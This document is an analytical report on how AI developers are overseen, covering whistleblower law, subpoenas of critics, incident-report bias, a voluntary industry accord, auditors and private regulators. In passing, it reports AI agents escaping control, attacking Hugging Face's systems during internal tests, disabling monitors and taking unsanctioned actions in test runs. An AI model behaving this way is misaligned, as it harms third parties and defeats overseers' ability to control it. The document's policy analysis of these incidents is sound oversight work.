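Altman said he was embarrassed that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

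The threat may have kept former employees quiet even though OpenAI never carried it out. Nobody knows how many of them had something to tell a regulator and decided not to.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly closes that gap, because the safety staff it protects can also report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not use contracts to stop such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

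The protection has limits that would have mattered in 2026:

- **Whom it covers.** An engineer who maintained OpenAI's package store, and saw the agents' messages there, might not count as someone responsible for safety risks. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, and an outside partner had built the exercises in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems.
- **What it covers.** In late May, few employees could reasonably have believed that the escaped agents threatened more than 50 lives or $1 billion in property. An employee who believed that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework would have had a better claim, since that would violate SB 53.
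- **Whom employees may tell.** The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover the press. The 15 attorneys general drew some of their most useful details from anonymous sources who had spoken to Reuters, and those sources took a risk that SB 53 would not have protected them from.

Other laws close some of these gaps. California protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or violation to the authorities. New York's general whistleblower law extends to contractors and former employees, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. Employees also speak more freely in public than the terms of 2024 would have allowed. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI staff warning of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. But investigators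 need specifics such as dates, log files and managers' names, which are much riskier for employees to disclose than a general warning.

Nonprofit groups are another source of information, and in 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several that had criticized it. At the time, it was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand that included his private communications about the bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that OpenAI had asked the group to name everyone it had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees.

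OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding the groups or coordinating with them. That was a fair question to ask Encode, because it had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Encode denied taking his money. But Kwon's reason does not account for everything OpenAI requested. Communications about a state safety bill had little to do with Musk's lawsuit, and a list of the former employees who had spoken to the Midas Project would have revealed the sources of OpenAI's critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

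Calvin objected to the subpoena and handed over nothing. Resisting a subpoena does not prove guilt, for either Encode or OpenAI. But Encode was a third party to a private lawsuit, whereas California was investigating OpenAI itself for possible violations of state law.

The subpoenas did not silence either group. Nolan reported that within months the Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The subpoenas' effect on people who had not yet spoken is harder to see. A former employee who learned that OpenAI had demanded a watchdog's contacts might well decide not to talk to the watchdog.

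### What incident reports can show

Reports on individual cases are useful for establishing the sequence of events. It is now public that a team at OpenAI raised a warning about six weeks before the attack, which suggests the need for a specific rule on who must act on such a warning and how quickly. OpenAI now requires staff to pause activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes.

Public evidence about AI incidents is weaker on causes than on what happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents and gave separate ratings for their confidence that an AI agent had acted and their confidence in the reason. For the Hugging Face attack, they had high confidence that an agent had acted but medium confidence in why. Developers supplied the main evidence for more than half of the entries in Lemieux and Abouzeid's table, which gives the companies considerable control over what outsiders can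 conclude.

These reports are also biased towards cases that were detected. Of the records in the study, only the UK AI Security Institute's included the total number of runs needed to calculate a rate. In July, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, or 8%. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled safeguards, so even this rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

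Incident counts without denominators can make the most open company look like the most dangerous one. Suppose two developers each have 50 serious incidents. One monitors every run and publishes everything it finds, while the other monitors a fifth of its runs and publishes half of what it finds. The public will hear of 50 incidents at the first company and five at the second.

OpenAI's disclosures have already been used against it. Its admission of more than 80 losses of control appears in the complaint against it, and Boone reports that Bonta also cited the company's publications on disabled monitors and on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Kaplow and Shavell's remedy, a lower penalty for those who report themselves, would help only if companies remained liable for the harm they cause and for misleading the public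 beforehand.

OpenAI has a point when it objects to being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of its own disclosure. That objection does not answer the claims about OpenAI's assurances and subpoena responses, which concern its conduct alone. But it is a good reason for a state to ask every large developer how many test runs it conducted, what share it monitored, and how many times it lost control of an agent, using the same definition of lost control for all of them. Until the other developers answer, nobody can tell whether 80 is a high number.

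## Self-policing and outside audits of AI developers

At the federal level, the companies have remained mostly responsible for counting and preventing such incidents. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a two-page voluntary accord on safety controls and audits.

### What the six companies promised

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to:

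1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that problems get fixed;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of these people and see that problems get fixed.

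The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn the four steps into law.

The accord has no penalty for breaking it. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies were "really going to be policing each other".

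Rivals have the skill to find faults in each other's released models, and a motive to publicize them. But they also share an interest in avoiding strict laws, as the cigarette companies did when they jointly planned their campaign to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. Huang told reporters that the developers were "moving together as one". Regular meetings to set standards also give developers an opportunity to agree on low ones.

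Trump also defended self-policing by saying that models are too complex for outsiders to "come out and get into". This argument has some merit, and it resembles the case for letting Boeing's engineers certify Boeing's planes. But METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine models if a company lets them.

Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had drafted the principles, so the industry clearly influenced the accord. Capture is harder to show because there was no federal safety law for the accord to weaken, so the public has lost nothing yet. That would change if Congress used the accord as a reason to override state laws or to pass none of its own. The libertarian Cato Institute takes a more favorable view. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation.

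### What has happened since

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

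The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

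These deadlines are easy to meet. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the first report in 2029 and still have kept its promise. The companies were also already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), so meeting a deadline will not prove that the accord changed anything.

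The auditor's job is also unclear. The White House said in December that the auditors would "monitor model safety", but under the accord they assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". As in Illinois, a company with modest safety aims could therefore pass with a dangerous model.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore audit controls it helped a developer design, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its scope. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would profit from rules that favored accredited firms. Stigler's theory would predict that it would ask for such rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

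### Five questions about an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 settles more of these details. A third approach, which Amodei proposed in November, is to put evaluators inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| | Joint Commitment | Illinois, SB 315 | SAFE AI Act draft |
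|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company | The government |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company | The company, but the fee may not depend on the result | Presumably the government, perhaps through a levy |
| What may the auditor see? | Undefined | Unredacted versions of what the company published, and its internal controls | Work inside the company |
| Who reads the report? | The board committee | State officials on request and the public, both with redactions | Presumably a new federal regulator |
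| What follows a bad report? | The company is supposed to fix the problem | A possible fine of up to $1 million for a first violation | The government could block a dangerous model |

The law firm Cooley (2026) fairly describes SB 315 as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, but the auditor depends on the company for next year's contract. Auditors in Gujarat were more lenient with plants that had hired them, so a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result probably does not remove the pressure to be lenient.

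Government evaluators would not need the company's goodwill to keep their jobs. They could also watch a test as it happened, whereas an annual auditor mostly sees what the company wrote down afterward. But the FAA's managers were government employees too, and some overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Evaluators who spend years in a developer's offices may come to see its problems as its staff do, the kind of influence Kwak described among bank regulators.

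Under Amodei's plan, a bad finding by the evaluators could lead the government to block risky training. The evaluators' independence would depend on who appoints them. If the company could choose or dismiss them, they would be closer to Illinois's auditors than to the officials in the SAFE AI Act draft. Neither Amodei's plan nor the draft is law, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start if Congress passed it.

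All three approaches need qualified people. Bramwell (2026) calls AI auditing a profession that does not exist in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* The first Illinois audits are about a year away, and the same few specialists may have offers from the federal government, auditing firms and the developers.

### The case for private regulators

Some scholars think private oversight could work better than a government agency if the government designed the market for it well. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Legislators would decide what outcomes they wanted, such as a maximum rate of a given harm. The government would then license several private regulators and require every developer to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the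 outcomes, and the government would withdraw the license of any that failed to achieve them.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. In a regulatory market, elected officials would still set the goals, and specialists who could earn private-sector salaries would work out how to meet them.

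Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a system that AI developers could choose to join. Developers that met the standards of a government-authorized private body would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that a central AI regulator would be vulnerable to capture. Private bodies would be easier to replace, since the government could revoke one body's authority without shutting down the whole system.

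Capture of a government agency is a serious risk, as the House committee's findings about the FAA suggest, and Wei and colleagues list capture of private regulators as a mechanism of influence too. Competition among private regulators can make it worse, because developers that can choose their regulator have a reason to choose a lenient one, just as issuers shopped for the best credit rating. Each regulator would also have very few customers. One that served two of the six companies in the accord would lose half its revenue if either left.

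Licensing is supposed to prevent this, but judging a regulator by outcomes is hard when the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.5% and a lax one lets it rise to 2%. After five years, the strict regulator has a 98% chance of a clean record and the lax one a 90% chance. To tell them apart, the government would have to look at how each did its work, which would require much of the expertise it was relying on them to provide.

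The protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes would also weaken one of the few checks that can cost a developer more than a state fine. If the private body was lax, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model would bear the losses. The protection would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which no customer caused, so OpenAI would remain exposed to claims such as the class action that Duball reports.

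A single industry body would prevent developers from choosing among regulators. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that American brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed such a body, which would test models before release. But the industry would then have only one body to capture, which is Ball's objection to a central agency.

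### How to reward a private regulator

Even honest private regulators need a reason to work hard. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to reward them, using an evolutionary model in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. "Bounty incentives" pay regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior. "Vigilant incentives" pay them unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behavior they should have caught.

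Bova and colleagues warn that bounties can fail because companies learn to adjust to the regulator they face. Suppose a thorough regulator spends $2 million a year more than a lax one, and the bounty is $10 million. A developer that knows its regulator is thorough will behave safely. The regulator then catches nothing, earns no bounty and is $2 million worse off than its lax competitor. Other regulators copy the lax one, and developers respond by cutting corners on safety.

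Now suppose that the government pays every regulator $5 million a year unless it discovers a miss. The thorough regulator keeps $3 million after its extra costs. If the lax regulator always misses unsafe behavior and the government discovers the miss with probability p, the lax regulator can expect 5 × (1 − p) million. Being thorough therefore pays when

p × reward > extra cost of being thorough

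With these figures, p must exceed 40%. If the government never checks, p is zero and the lax regulator keeps the $5 million. The vigilant scheme therefore needs something like the random re-checks in Gujarat.

The model simplifies a lot. Real regulators also care about their reputation, and a government may disagree with a regulator about what the regulator should have caught. But neither the accord nor SB 315 provides for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests, so an auditor who does a quick job currently has little reason to expect to be found out.

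### Do other industries predict what AI developers will do?

According to the argument from other industries, AI developers gain from hiding problems, know far more than their overseers, and face weak checks. Companies in a similar position have deceived the public, so AI developers can be expected to do the same.

The claim about incentives holds up well, since state fines are tiny compared with the cost of delaying a new model. Unlike the leaders of cigarette companies, the leaders of frontier developers publicly say that they fear their own product, and Amodei has asked for a law that could stop Anthropic's next training run. Some of that fear is probably sincere, but fear of a disaster does not reliably prevent one. Boeing had good reason to fear a crash, and its staff still misled the FAA.

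The information gap between AI developers and outsiders is narrower than usual for released models and wider for unreleased ones. Anyone with an account can test a released model, and millions of users may notice a fault within days, whereas DuPont's neighbors could not test their own blood for C8 in 1980. Outsiders cannot see a model that a developer uses only internally, even though it can affect them. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

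Developers also know less about their own products than many of the older companies did. Philip Morris had measured how smokers compensated for diluted smoke, whereas OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Because a developer can't conceal what it hasn't discovered, more of its false assurances will probably be honest mistakes. Such mistakes can still harm the public, and they make deliberate deception harder to prove.

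State fines, voluntary promises and auditors are weak checks on AI developers. The courts and the European Commission, which has much greater powers, are stronger checks. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock offering warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But strong formal powers did not prevent cheating at Volkswagen and Boeing, which both needed official approval before they could sell their products. American AI developers do not need such approval.

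The weakest step in this argument is inferring how companies will behave from these conditions. The famous cases show that misconduct can happen under such conditions, but not that it usually does. Companies with similar incentives have behaved very differently. Many Chinese power plants reported their own violations, and Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about one in ten large American companies was committing securities fraud in an average year.

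Even a low rate of concealment would matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six developers had an independent one-in-ten chance each year of hiding something serious. The chance that at least one did so would be 47% in one year (1 − 0.9⁶) and 85% over three years. A public official can therefore want better checks without believing that most developers are dishonest.

### Signs that AI developers are different

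Frontier developers publish damaging findings about themselves more readily than the older companies did. The accord's language about models hacking other systems followed disclosures by three of its signatories, as Mascellino (2026) observed in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic found and announced a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and the tobacco files contain no comparable disclosure.

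These disclosures are easy to overrate. Most came after Hugging Face had made the subject impossible to avoid, and nobody outside the companies knows what they left out.

Information also gets out faster. The New York Times reported on internal OpenAI emails on 29 September, less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary, the emails showed executives pushing for faster testing, and staff had raised security concerns months before the attack. Philip Morris's 1967 memo on compensation took decades to become public. Researchers who can easily find another job are harder to silence than factory workers in a company town. But leaks depend on someone being willing to take a risk, and in this case they came too late to prevent the harm. The emails also suggest a similarity to Boeing, where engineers' warnings reached only colleagues who had a deadline to meet.

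The lack of settled standards also makes misconduct easier. Illinois's auditors will have to judge companies against safety frameworks that can be vague, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. The industry has no agreed equivalent of the emissions limit that Volkswagen's cars broke. A company therefore rarely needs to lie to evade oversight, because it can pick a favorable test, define the auditor's scope narrowly or decide that an event did not meet the reporting threshold.

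The closest precedent for an AI developer is probably DuPont, which chose a lenient definition of "normal" and decided it had nothing to report. A developer could also build software that recognizes a test, as Volkswagen did, but this would be riskier because many engineers would know about it and any of them could tell a reporter.

### Predictions

If this reading is right, over the next two years we can expect developers to comply formally with the promises that are easy to keep, audits to be favorable, and most bad news to come from somebody other than the auditor. The thresholds below are rough but specific enough to test these predictions.

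| Prediction | When to check | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| At least five of the six signatories will name an external auditor, but no more than two will publish the audit's scope and the auditor's other business with them | End of March 2027 | Four or more publish both |
| California's first yearly summary will list fewer than ten critical safety incidents | When the state publishes it in 2027 | Dozens of incidents, which would suggest that developers report more than they have to |
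| No more than one signatory will publish an auditor's finding that a control failed, unless the company had already disclosed the failure | End of 2027 | Three or more do so |
| Staff, victims, journalists or legal demands will expose more serious problems with unreleased models than external auditors will | End of 2028 | Auditors are the first to expose most of them |
| At least nine in ten of the first Illinois audits will find that the developer "substantially complied" | Early 2029 | A quarter or more do not |

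High pass rates in Illinois would be ambiguous on their own, because honest developers would pass too. The better test is whether a developer that passed turns out to have broken its framework in the same year.

The two views of AI developers differ most clearly on what companies will do now that disclosure has legal consequences. If developers are unusually candid, OpenAI should publish at least as many incidents per monitored test run in 2027 as it did in the second half of 2026, despite California's lawsuit. If they respond to liability as older industries did, the rate should fall. The rate could also fall because the models had become safer, so an overseer would have to search a sample of the logs independently to determine the cause.
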